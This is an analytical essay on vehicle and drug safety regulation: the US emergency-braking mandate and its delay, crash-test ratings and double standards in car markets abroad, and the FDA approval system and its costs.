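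The difference matters because most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph. NHTSA counted 1,798 deaths in rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, and 6,272 pedestrian deaths. About 77 percent of the pedestrians died in the dark. A system that slows a car by 10 mph before a low-speed crash can satisfy the commitment but do nothing in the faster crashes that cause most deaths. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

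Braking systems now perform well beyond what carmakers promised in 2016. About 65 percent of new vehicles passed the stricter braking tests in NHTSA's ratings programme, and IIHS says current systems can typically detect pedestrians, partly because of its own tests. But according to the published version of *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026), no system on sale meets all the rule's requirements. Any additional safety from the rule will therefore come from better performance, which a count of equipped cars doesn't measure.

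The deadline for most carmakers is still 1 September 2029, but it will probably move. A November 2024 amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarified some requirements and denied the other requests for changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, then asked a federal appeals court to review the rule.

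On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying compliance with its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, to September 2031 for major carmakers and September 2032 for small ones (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The public has 60 days to comment before the agency can make the change final. NHTSA says the technology has progressed less than it expected, and that 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light in its preliminary tests. It also wants data on systems that brake when nothing is in the way.

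Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, noting that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking and that carmakers had more than five years to comply. The 90 percent figure is weak support, since it counts systems that may fall far short of the rule. But the agency's position is awkward too, because in 2024 it justified the rule partly by reporting that many 2019 and 2020 models could repeatedly avoid a stopped car or a test mannequin at speeds above those in its existing tests.

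NHTSA estimates that two more years of vehicles that fall short of the standard would lead to about 720 more deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. That assumes carmakers make no improvements in the meantime. The better the systems they sell in 2029 and 2030 without the rule, the fewer deaths the delay would cause and the less safety the rule itself would add.

### What driver assistance did on Texas roads

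Emergency braking usually comes packaged with other driver-assistance features, such as warnings when a car drifts out of its lane. Maheshri and colleagues studied these packages using data on every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and police crash reports. Because the data include vehicles that never crashed, the study avoids the selection problem in most research based on crash records.

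Carmakers often fitted the systems to the expensive versions of a model first. The top version of the Acura MDX got them in model year 2015, the middle version in 2018, and the basic version not at all during the period. The study tests whether crashes of a given version fell when it gained the systems, relative to other versions of the same model and year. This removes most differences between buyers of different vehicles, such as an Acura and a pickup.

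Vehicles with the systems had 14 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 11 percent fewer crashes with other vehicles. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by about a third. The estimated effect on fatal crashes involving several vehicles was close to zero, but the uncertainty ranged from a 22 percent fall to a 28 percent rise.

These results replace those in the 2024 draft, which overstated the benefit several times over. The draft reported that the systems cut all crashes by more than half and fatal crashes by nearly two thirds. It covered only vehicles that appeared in police reports and did not control for model year, so some of the reported benefit may have come from other differences between newer and older cars.

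The published results may understate the effect, because the data record whether a version offered the systems and some buyers may have declined them. The results might also overstate it if safer drivers chose the better-equipped versions. To check this, Maheshri and colleagues compared the income, education, family size and other traits of more than 200,000 owners and found mostly small differences. They also found no rise in the share of buyers who chose a higher version once it had the systems.

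The study is hard to apply to the braking rule, mainly because it measures a whole package of safety systems together. It found the clearest reduction in deaths in single-vehicle crashes, where a lane warning might wake a drowsy driver. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the vehicle ahead, and the study found no clear effect on fatal crashes of that kind. We can also infer little from the systems on sale before 2019 about what a system that stops from 62 mph would do.

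### Whether a mandate is still justified

The 2024 draft used its findings to argue against requiring the systems by law. According to the draft, a mandate is justified only if buyers do not understand the benefit, some buyers cannot get the equipment, or much of the benefit goes to other people, and none of these conditions applied.

The draft compares the value of the safety systems to a buyer with their price to judge how well informed buyers were. An American has roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in a car crash and owns about six cars in a lifetime, so the chance of dying in any one of them is about 0.17 percent. Cutting that risk by two thirds removes 0.11 percentage points, which is worth about $6,640 to the buyer at $6 million per life. A basic package cost $4,248 on average and an advanced one $7,000, so the draft concludes that people who bought the systems were reasonably well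 informed.

The published estimates undermine this argument. If fatal single-vehicle crashes fall by a third, and these make up nearly half of all fatal crashes, the risk of dying falls by only about 16 percent. On the same assumptions, that reduction is worth about $1,600, or $3,200 at $12 million per life. Even the higher figure is less than the price of the basic package. Buyers may have wanted the comfort features or hoped to avoid minor crashes, but these figures are no longer evidence that they judged the safety benefit accurately. The lower benefit also weakens the case for making everyone pay for the full package.

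The published version calls a mandate premature, whereas an earlier version rejected one outright. It gives two reasons: nobody had yet properly weighed the benefits against the cost of installation, and few vehicles on the road had the systems. It also reports that insurers were not yet willing to offer discounts for cars with the systems. Carmakers were therefore rolling out the systems without an important market incentive.

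Protecting people outside the car is a stronger reason for equipment rules than Maheshri and colleagues allowed in the draft. They point out that their estimate for fatal crashes already includes pedestrians and people in other vehicles, so it does not understate the total benefit. But buyers compare the price with only their own share of that benefit. Suppose a better sensor costs $300 and prevents $200 of expected harm to the car's occupants and $200 to pedestrians. The sensor is worth fitting because it prevents $400 of harm in total, but a buyer who considers only the family in the car will not pay $300 for it.

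The published version argues that such benefits to others are probably modest, since the systems clearly reduced only fatal crashes that involved a single vehicle. But US crash records normally class a car that hits a pedestrian as a single-vehicle crash, so some of the lives saved may have been pedestrians' lives. Pedestrians made up 17 percent of US road deaths in 2019, and the fronts of light vehicles struck 65 percent of those pedestrians. IIHS estimates that braking systems with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent. NHTSA doubts that ratings would spread pedestrian detection as quickly as they spread ordinary emergency braking, because it protects people outside the car.

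The evidence on cheap cars is more mixed. The draft found that 2019 vehicles with and without the systems sold across almost the same range of prices, so some cheap cars had them, but the range doesn't show how many. The draft's method relies on carmakers fitting the systems to expensive versions of a model first, so buyers who could afford only the basic version often went without. Used-car buyers are also limited to what new-car buyers wanted years earlier.

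Under a mandate, these people would get the equipment but also have to pay for it, and some would rather keep the money. The 2016 commitment has largely settled this issue for basic emergency braking, since almost every new car now has it. The 2024 rule is much easier to defend as protection for pedestrians, especially at night, than as a way to bring emergency braking to people with less money.

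### Do drivers cancel the benefit?

A driver who feels safer may drive faster or pay less attention. Suppose a device would cut deaths by 20 percent if nobody changed how they drove, but deaths fall by only 15 percent. Drivers have then offset a quarter of the benefit. If the offset were complete, equipment rules would add no safety.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the first federal standards had not reduced road deaths. He projected deaths from the trend before the standards and found that actual deaths afterwards were no lower. He thought belted motorists drove faster to save time, which kept their risk about the same. In his account, fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians were killed.

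Other researchers disputed both the projection and the data. Leon Robertson objected in 1977 that Peltzman had included deaths of motorcyclists, whom the car standards did not protect and whose numbers were growing fast. Robert Crandall and John Graham re-estimated the effect in 1984 with more years of data. They found signs of offsetting behaviour, but the standards still saved many lives overall. Low belt use may also explain Peltzman's result, because drivers who don't wear a belt are neither protected by it nor encouraged by it to speed.

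Later work on seat belts found that riskier driving offset little of their benefit. Cohen and Einav examined whether belt laws increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, as they should have if drivers who had just started wearing belts became more reckless. They found no measurable increase.

The best evidence for a large offset concerns airbags. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers and accounted for cautious people being more likely to buy cars with airbags and antilock brakes. They found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. However, a small sample would also produce a non-significant result if airbags worked moderately well, so the study does not establish that the offset was complete.

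The Texas study, by two of the same economists, suggests the opposite. Its estimates include any change in how people drove, and crashes still fell by 11 to 14 percent. Drivers therefore did not cancel out the benefit of driver assistance, though the study cannot show whether they offset part of it.

The evidence therefore suggests that drivers offset almost none of the benefit of seat belts and less than all of the benefit of driver assistance. It does not settle how much they offset the benefit of airbags. If drivers had offset a quarter of the benefit of every device, which is more than the seat-belt studies support, the number of lives credited to federal standards would fall from 552,174 to about 414,000.

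Even a small offset from riskier driving can matter to people outside the car. An airbag does not protect a cyclist the driver hits, so any extra speed it encourages only adds to the cyclist's risk. Emergency braking that detects pedestrians protects some of the people exposed to that added risk.

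## Crash-test ratings and car markets with weak rules

Most new American cars protect their occupants better than the law requires, partly because buyers can look up each model's results in independent crash tests, which gives carmakers an incentive to exceed the minimum. In much of Latin America and Africa, where the rules are weaker and buyers have had less information, the same companies sell cars that perform far worse in a crash.

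### How IIHS tests and rates cars

IIHS, the insurers' research institute, began rating cars in 1995. According to its *About our tests*, the institute buys cars from dealers, though carmakers can pay for extra tests. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test.

In the original front test, called moderate overlap, a car traveling at 40 mph hits a barrier that covers 40 percent of its width. Engineers measure how far the structure collapses into the cabin and read the sensors in a dummy. They also put greasepaint on the dummy to see what it hits. IIHS added a side test in 2003 because the barrier in the government's test was too low to strike a dummy's head. Later it added a roof test and a "small overlap" front test, in which the barrier covers 25 percent of the car's width.

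When side testing began, about one car in five earned a good rating, and nearly all the others were rated poor. Nearly all current designs would earn a good rating in that test.

### The estimate of 48,352 lives saved

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that better test results saved 48,352 lives in the United States from 1999 to 2024. In their counterfactual, the share of rated cars on the road with a good rating stays at its starting level. For each year and each test, they calculated:

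lives saved = D · E · (g − g₀) / (1 − E · g)

D is the number of deaths that year in the type of crash the test represents, g is the share of cars with a good rating, and g₀ is that share at the start. E, the effectiveness of a good rating, is how much lower the death rate per registered vehicle is in good-rated cars than in all other rated cars.

Suppose 1,000 people die in a year, a good rating halves the risk, and the share of good cars has risen from 20 to 80 percent. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.6, or 500 lives saved. Without the improvement, 1,500 people would have died.

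| Test | Lives saved | Effectiveness, belted occupants | Effectiveness, unbelted occupants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Small overlap front, driver's side | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
| Small overlap front, passenger's side | 185 | 3% | 16% |
| Side | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |

Federal rules were changing cars over the same period, so Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the rules from that of the ratings. They restricted the data to vehicles with frontal airbags and, from a chosen model year, to vehicles that also had side airbags and stability control. If every car in a comparison has these devices, they can't explain why fewer people die in the good-rated ones.

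The total depends on when the restriction starts. It is 50,349 if it starts when NHTSA proposed the relevant rules, 52,937 if it starts with the final rules, and 55,149 if it starts with the compliance deadlines. With no restriction, it is 54,887. Schumacher and colleagues chose the final-rule version because it fell in the middle. They then calculated that total separately for belted and unbelted people, since fewer occupants of worse-rated cars wore belts. This lowered the total to 48,352, the smallest of the five figures.

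All five versions hold the share of good cars fixed, so the range leaves out the largest uncertainty. Simons and colleagues made a similar assumption when they credited federal standards with saving lives, and it is no more reliable here. NHTSA proposed its tougher side-impact requirements in May 2004, only a year after IIHS began side testing, and side airbags helped carmakers satisfy both. The two programmes' totals therefore can't be added, because both may include the benefit of the same airbag.

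Schumacher and colleagues reply that the timing of the improvement supports crediting the ratings. For example, about 90 percent of rated vehicles were already rated good in the side test by model year 2012, when NHTSA added a side pole test to its own star ratings. This is reasonable evidence that ratings sped up the improvement, but it doesn't show that four in five cars would still have fallen short two decades later if IIHS had never tested them.

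Most of the effectiveness figures are also not adjusted for the driver's age and sex or the vehicle's weight, though they do account for belt use and some equipment. Good-rated cars tend to be newer, so they may differ in other ways that affect deaths. Schumacher and colleagues describe their figures as close to those of earlier studies that adjusted for such differences, but the match is uneven. For the driver's-side small overlap test, Teoh and Monfort found in 2023 that drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The new study compares good-rated cars with all others combined, which should produce a smaller gap, yet it uses 20 and 25 percent. For the moderate overlap test, which accounts for half of the lives saved, Charles Farmer's adjusted estimate from 2005 was a 34 percent reduction across all crashes, with a margin of error that included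 zero.

IIHS is evaluating its own programme, and it reports a benefit of $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers have contributed. That ratio leaves out what buyers paid for stronger structures and extra airbags, so it measures the return on insurers' money rather than the return to society. The $538 billion is also too low in some respects, because it excludes improvements to models that IIHS never rated and deaths in which nobody recorded whether the person wore a seat belt.

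### Roof strength above the legal minimum

Roof strength is a clearer case, because IIHS and the government measured nearly the same thing. In both tests a machine presses a metal plate against the roof, and the score is the force the roof withstands divided by the vehicle's weight. In early 2009 the law required a ratio of 1.5, while IIHS required 4 for a good rating, 3.25 for acceptable and 2.5 for marginal. Only four of the first 12 small SUVs IIHS tested earned a good rating, according to Autoblog's *IIHS debuts new roof strength crash test, small SUVs rated first* (2009).

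Two months later the government raised its own minimum. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Roof Crush Resistance; Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2009) required a ratio of 3 for vehicles weighing up to 6,000 pounds fully loaded, with full compliance by September 2015. Heavier vehicles, up to 10,000 pounds, had to reach only 1.5. By 2022 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested had a ratio of at least 4, so IIHS dropped the test.

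Carmakers therefore went well beyond the law, though the gap is smaller than it looks from the numbers. The federal test presses on one side of the roof and then on the other side of the same vehicle, so a roof that still reaches 3 on the second side may score higher than 3 on the first. Schumacher and colleagues describe the federal requirement as similar to a good rating in one passage and as low in the marginal range in another. By the published thresholds, 3 is in the upper part of the marginal range.

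The gain in lives was modest despite the large response, an estimated 90 or so a year for the roof test. NHTSA calculated that a stronger roof could matter in only 667 of more than 10,000 yearly rollover deaths, and that its rule would prevent 135 of them. It put the rule's total cost at $875 million to $1.4 billion a year, or roughly $6.5 million to $10 million per death prevented, ignoring injuries. NHTSA had to publish these estimates, whereas a ratings body can set a threshold of 4 without showing that the last increase in strength is worth the cost.

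### Carmakers improve what the test measures

Ratings can lead carmakers to improve only the part of the car that the test measures. The small overlap test that IIHS began in 2012 crashed only the driver's side. After it began, 13 carmakers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough to earn a good rating on that side. The Toyota RAV4's structure came 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver's-side test, and its door opened.

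Mandated standards that require a test result have the same weakness, but a ratings body can correct it faster. IIHS was rating the passenger's side by 2017, the year after it published these results. NHTSA asked for comments on roof strength in 2001, proposed a rule in 2005 and gave carmakers until 2015 to comply fully for lighter vehicles.

### What the same companies sell elsewhere

Global NCAP, an international organisation that promotes crash-test ratings, has crashed cars from weakly regulated markets into their counterparts from other markets.

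| Car with weaker protection | Car with stronger protection | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Grand i10, Mexico | Hyundai Accent, United States | Two airbags against six; unstable structure against stable |
| Peugeot Partner Patagónica, Argentina | Peugeot Rifter, Chile | Two airbags against six; unstable structure against stable |
| New Nissan NP300 Hardbody, Africa | Used 2015 Nissan Navara, Europe | Driver probably killed against driver probably able to walk away |

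RoadSafe's *Global NCAP's Car to Car Test Demonstrates Zero Star Double Standard* reports that each Hyundai was the cheapest sedan the company sold in that country. Global NCAP said the Mexican car would earn zero stars. The Nissans received zero and four stars, according to Motoring Research's *Crash test highlights vehicle safety 'double standard'*. Global NCAP's *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates 'zero star' double standard* reports that both Peugeots complied with local law, although the Argentine one was a design about 25 years old.

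These tests show that carmakers that know how to build a safer car do not always sell it where the law allows a less safe one, but they can't show how common this is. Campaigners chose the pairs to make a point, each pair was crashed only once, and the cars were related models, not identical ones. The heavier car also has an advantage in a two-car collision.

### Evidence from countries that tightened their rules

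Brazil required carmakers to fit frontal airbags to 8 percent of cars of existing models in 2010, 15 percent in 2012, 60 percent in 2013 and all of them from January 2014. Antilock brakes also became standard in 2014. No before-and-after study appears to have tested whether these rules saved lives. *Effectiveness of road safety interventions*, a 2024 survey of the research, found no impact evaluations of vehicle measures or protective equipment from Latin America. The only one it found from a lower-middle-income country was from Cambodia, so it found none from India.

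In *Novas tecnologias nos veículos e a redução da sinistralidade no trânsito*, a study for a Brazilian government institute, Ferreira (2024) used police records of crashes on federal highways in 2021 and 2022 and adjusted for how far cars of each age travel. Newer cars had less severe crashes per kilometre. This is consistent with the rules having helped, but newer cars also have less worn tyres and brakes, and the study has no comparison group of cars unaffected by the rules.

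According to Ferreira, Chevrolet, Honda, Nissan and Toyota improved safety with or without government tax incentives, while Fiat, Peugeot, Volkswagen and Renault did the minimum the regulator required unless they received them. A mandate would therefore add little to the safety of the first four companies' cars and much more to that of the others. However, Brazil's regulator agrees on new requirements with the carmakers, so a rule may partly reflect what they were already prepared to do.

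UChicago Medicine's *Study shows how low-cost auto safety features would reduce traffic deaths* describes a 2020 model by Kavi Bhalla and Kevin Gleason of the University of Chicago. They assumed that every car in Latin America and the Caribbean had safety technologies common in rich countries, and applied estimates of how well each one works. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Improving the Crash Safety Performance of Vehicles Saves Lives* (2020) reports that better vehicle design would reduce traffic deaths by about 33,000 a year, or 28 percent. Stability control with antilock brakes would prevent 22,800 deaths, pedestrian-friendly front ends 7,100, frontal airbags 4,100 and side airbags 3,300. These add up to more than 33,000 because more than one technology could prevent some of the same deaths.

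*Estimated potential death and disability averted with vehicle safety interventions* (Antona-Makoshi, Muslim and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method for Southeast Asia and also found the largest benefit from stability control.

Such models estimate what the equipment could do, not what a law would add. Schumacher and colleagues assume no progress without ratings, and Bhalla and Gleason compare today's cars with a fully equipped fleet, so neither study estimates what carmakers would have done anyway. A law on new cars also takes many years to reach the whole fleet.

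### How much of the gap is income?

Poorer buyers have less to spend on safety, so some of the gap would exist under any law. Ferreira found that the cheap models that sell best in Brazil are markedly less safe than premium ones. A costly mandate could do harm if it led people to keep old cars longer. In Brazil, cars more than ten years old carry about three times the risk of newer ones.

Several facts suggest that income is not the whole explanation. Argentina and Chile have broadly similar incomes, yet Peugeot sold a much weaker van in Argentina than in Chile. Local production may explain part of the difference, since Peugeot built the older model in Argentina and the newer one in Europe. Within Latin America, the 2024 results reported by Global NCAP ranged from zero stars for a Citroën C3 Aircross to five for a Kia K3. Global NCAP also gave five stars that year to the Maruti Suzuki Dzire,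 a mass-market Indian car with six airbags as standard.

*A introdução de novas tecnologias nos veículos e a redução da sinistralidade* (Ferreira, 2024) examines the carmakers' argument that thin margins rule out more safety equipment on cheap models. Those models usually have electric windows, air conditioning and multimedia systems, which cost as much as many safety devices or somewhat less, so buyers can evidently pay for extras. They may not know how much protection they are giving up, or they may know and prefer features such as air conditioning. Many cheap cars also go to governments, companies and rental firms, where the managers who choose the cars are not the people who would be hurt in a crash.

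*The potential for vehicle safety design in Brazil*, from the UK's Transport Research Laboratory, attributes "at least some of the difference" in casualty rates between emerging and industrialised markets to weak regulation. The evidence supports that claim but not a much stronger one, because nobody has measured how much of the gap is due to each of income, law and information.

### Ratings in place of a mandate

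IIHS credits its ratings with saving 48,352 lives over 26 years, while NHTSA credits federal standards with saving 27,723 in 2019 alone. Both figures assume that vehicle safety would otherwise have stayed at a fixed baseline, and the federal one depends heavily on seat belts, but the difference is large. The available counts therefore do not support IADB's claim that market forces, working through ratings, have improved vehicle safety more than regulation has in mature economies.

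Ratings are better at raising safety above a legal minimum than at replacing that minimum. They work when a trusted body tests most models, buyers consult the results and the buyers are the people at risk. Under those conditions, American carmakers strengthened roofs and structures without waiting for a law. But a carmaker can accept a bad rating and compete on price. Latin NCAP, the ratings programme for Latin America, has tested cars since 2010 and published results for more than 150 models. Yet companies in the region were still selling zero-star cars in 2024. A mandated standard would take those cars off the market.

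American ratings have also never been the only safeguard, because every car that IIHS tests must already meet the federal standards. The institute itself did not consider information enough. In Senate testimony in June 2008, the year before it began rating roofs, it supported raising the legal minimum for roof strength to at least 3 (IIHS 2008).

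## Drug approval: more evidence before sale, and later sale

US carmakers certify their own cars, but a drug firm may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved the drug. This requirement makes firms learn more about their products. It also makes patients wait, and it keeps some drugs off the market permanently because testing them would cost more than they could earn.

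### How a drug reaches the US market

A firm starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials, which can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. These trials normally have three phases.

| Phase | Typical number of people | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | How the body handles the drug, and which doses are tolerable |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Whether the drug seems to work, at what dose, and with what side effects |
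| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Whether it does better than a placebo or an existing treatment, and what less common harms it causes |

In phase 3 trials, researchers usually assign patients to the new drug or the comparison at random. This avoids the selection bias that undermines much research on seat belts.

The firm then applies for approval, submitting its trial results, manufacturing methods and a proposed label. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that an application can exceed 100,000 pages. The FDA aims to decide within about ten months, or six for drugs it gives priority. It approves a drug for specific uses and doses, with specific warnings, so a careful review can prevent harm even from a drug that deserves approval.

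Human trials typically take five to ten years, so gathering evidence takes up most of the wait and the FDA's review relatively little. About 90 percent of the drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug kills one user in 10,000, the chance of at least one such death among 3,000 people given it in a trial is only about 26 percent. Firms must therefore keep reporting suspected side effects after approval, and the FDA can add warnings or seek a drug's withdrawal.

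Congress created this system in two main steps. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and a 1938 law then required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. According to an FDA history of drug trials, the law did not specify which tests firms had to run, but it let officials block a drug. If they raised no objection within a fixed period, the firm could start selling it.

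The 1962 amendments followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The drug never reached the general US market because an FDA reviewer kept asking for more safety data. The 1938 law already allowed the delay that protected Americans. The amendments mainly added a duty to prove, through well-controlled studies, that a drug works. They also required the FDA's explicit consent, where its silence had previously counted as approval, and gave the agency more control over human trials.

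### Why a firm might not test its own drug

An invented example shows how a duty to test can change a firm's decision. Suppose a trial costs $100 million, and doctors cannot tell from experience whether a drug works. An untested drug earns $500 million. A successful trial raises that to $600 million because doctors have more confidence in the drug, and a failed trial reduces it to zero.

| | Drug with a 60% chance of working | Drug with a 10% chance of working |
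|---|---|---|
| Expected profit if sold untested | $500 million | $500 million |
| Expected profit if tested first | $260 million | −$40 million |
| Firm's choice without the duty | Sell untested | Sell untested |
| Firm's choice with the duty | Test | Abandon |

The duty makes the firm invest in a trial of the first drug. It also makes the firm abandon the second, which had only a one in ten chance of helping people. Patients who need the first drug have to wait for the trial, whether or not the drug works.

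If doctors were more sceptical and an untested drug earned only $100 million, the firm would test the first drug even if no law required it. The amount of evidence the duty adds therefore depends on how much more buyers will pay for a tested drug.

### What firms had proved by 1962

The best evidence on this comes from an official review of drugs already on sale. The 1962 amendments required the FDA to check whether drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone were also effective. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Organized Collections*, the academy's research council began the review in April 1966 at the FDA's request. Panels of medical experts judged each claim on a drug's label, using the scientific literature and evidence from the manufacturers.

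The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of drug efficacy study evaluations in labeling and advertising* reports that the review covered more than 80 percent of drugs then on the market, and that both the evidence and the labelling claims were of low quality. The panel on heart and circulation drugs found no well-designed controlled trials in several categories.

The FDA then made its own decisions, and by 1984 it had classed 2,225 of 3,443 products as effective and 1,051, or 31 percent, as not effective, with 167 still to decide. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that a product counts as effective if the evidence supports at least one of the uses on its label. Many of the products that passed may therefore also have carried unproven claims. A product failed if it lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness, so some that failed may have worked.

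These results describe what firms had proved up to the 1960s, so they only approximate what would have happened without the mandate. Controlled trials were still new, and doctors would probably have demanded more of them over time. But once the review began, firms stood to lose any product they could not support, so they had good reason to produce whatever evidence they had or could get. They still lacked enough evidence for nearly a third of the products. Firms had sold these products for years, and market incentives had not led anyone to show that they worked.

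The review also shows why it matters when a firm must prove its case. A firm that can't sell until it does so loses money through delay and has a reason to finish its trials, whereas a firm already selling keeps earning during the delay. The FDA published its final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, in a case whose original file number dates from 1976. A few other cases remain open, including one on slow-release nitroglycerin capsules, and the agency lets firms keep selling those drugs until it decides.

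The duty has not produced strong evidence for every new drug. An investigation in the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Approved — And Ineffective* judged that most of 429 drugs the FDA approved from 2013 to 2022 had inadequate evidence of benefit. That verdict depends on how strict the standard of evidence is. The FDA can accept an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, when measuring survival would take years. Still, if firms often supply no more evidence than the FDA requires, its demands probably influence how much they test more than doctors' demands do.

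### Supplements, which need no approval

Dietary supplements show what firms do today when they can sell a health product without approval. Under a 1994 law, US companies can sell vitamins, herbs and other supplements without first proving that they are safe or effective. The products must still be accurately labelled and free of hidden drugs, but the FDA generally has to find violations after sales begin.

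Tucker and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, counted 776 supplements in which the FDA had found undeclared drugs between 2007 and 2016. Companies sold most of them for sexual enhancement or weight loss. The hidden drug in the weight-loss products was usually sibutramine, an appetite suppressant that its maker withdrew from the US market in 2010 because of heart risks. The FDA looks for such products where it suspects them, so the count is a poor guide to the share of all supplements that contain hidden drugs.

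Wrong doses are also a problem in more ordinary products. Pieter Cohen and colleagues tested 25 brands of melatonin gummies, a sleep aid, in *Quantity of Melatonin and CBD in Melatonin Gummies Sold in the US* (2023). In 22 of the 25, the amount of melatonin differed from the label by more than 10 percent. One product contained none, and the others ranged from 74 to 347 percent of the stated dose.

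Buyers cannot measure the melatonin in a gummy, so a maker gains little from getting the dose right. Some brands pay independent laboratories to certify their contents, but evidently too few buyers insist on certification to make the other brands label their doses accurately.

The comparison probably exaggerates what would happen to medicines without approval. Doctors, hospitals and insurers choose or pay for most prescription drugs, and they can judge evidence better than a shopper can. Makers of patented drugs also have more reason to pay for trials, because they keep most of the reward, whereas a firm that proves a common herb works cannot stop competitors from selling the same herb. Hidden drugs are already illegal in supplements, so the cases that Tucker and colleagues counted reflect weak enforcement as well as the lack of approval.

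### The fall in new drugs after 1962

The number of new drugs fell sharply after the amendments. Sam Peltzman, the economist who later questioned the benefits of car safety standards, examined this decline in his paper *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973).

| Average per year | 1951–1962 | 1963–1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs based on a new chemical | 42 | 16 |
| Other new drugs, mainly new combinations of existing ones | 298 | 94 |

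To estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman related the number of new drugs before 1962 to the size of the drug market, then projected that relationship forward. It predicted about as many new drugs after 1962 as before, so he attributed nearly all of the fall in new drugs to the amendments.

Peltzman then used sales and prices to estimate the value of the missing drugs, based on how much more buyers would have paid for new drugs than they were charged. He also tested whether the law had kept out useless drugs. If doctors learn from experience which drugs work, sales of useless ones should fall after a few years. So if the law had kept useless drugs out, sales of drugs introduced before 1962 should have fallen faster than sales of later ones. He found little difference. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers far more in lost innovation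 than they saved them on ineffective drugs, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) is a comment on the study, published in the same journal. One weakness of the study is its projection, which assumes that nothing else changed in 1962. Firms may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide would have made doctors and manufacturers more cautious under any law. The number of new drugs relative to research spending also fell in Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked, though it fell by less than in the United States. The amendments therefore probably caused only part of the US decline.

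Peltzman's measure of usefulness is harder to defend because it relies on doctors abandoning drugs that don't work. Steady sales are weak evidence that a drug helps patients, since the official review found hundreds of products that doctors were still prescribing without good evidence of effectiveness.

But the review explains only part of the fall. If 31 percent of the 42 new chemicals a year would have failed it, about 29 would have passed, far more than the 16 a year introduced after 1962. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the law, together with whatever else changed, deprived patients of some drugs that worked. The failure rate covers all types of product, and new chemicals may have done better than combinations.

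Testing also became much more expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and that development times grew from a couple of years to most of a decade. Part of the added cost paid for the evidence the law was meant to produce, so not all of it was waste. The added cost becomes a loss when a useful drug can't earn enough to cover it, as with the second drug in the invented example.

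*Peltzman Revisited* looks at more recent changes and concludes that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Because those vaccines had still been through randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, their faster approval is good evidence that saving time can be extremely valuable, but not that the FDA should have asked for less proof.

### Faster review in exchange for fees

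The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 allows more direct study of delay, because it changed how long firms waited after finishing their trials but not what they had to prove. Drug firms agreed to pay fees, which the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate that faster review gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that firms later withdrew for safety reasons. This upper limit is extreme because it assumes that the law was to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

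Philipson and colleagues estimated a total economic benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion, which corresponds to their life-year gains at $100,000 per life-year. Those gains are not a count of people who lived longer. The total includes $7 billion to $11 billion in extra profits for drug firms. The consumers' share, $7 billion to $20 billion, would be worth 70,000 to 200,000 life-years at the same rate.

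The upper limit on losses also looks too low, largely because of one drug. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Philipson and colleagues estimated 1,349 deaths from side effects that doctors, patients and firms had reported to the FDA, but such reports miss most cases. David Graham and colleagues (2005) instead compared patients in a large Californian health plan and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44 percent were fatal, as they assumed, 39,000 to 62,000 people died. At the 16.2 years per death that Philipson and colleagues used, that is about 630,000 to 1 million life-years, at least twice their highest estimate of the gains.

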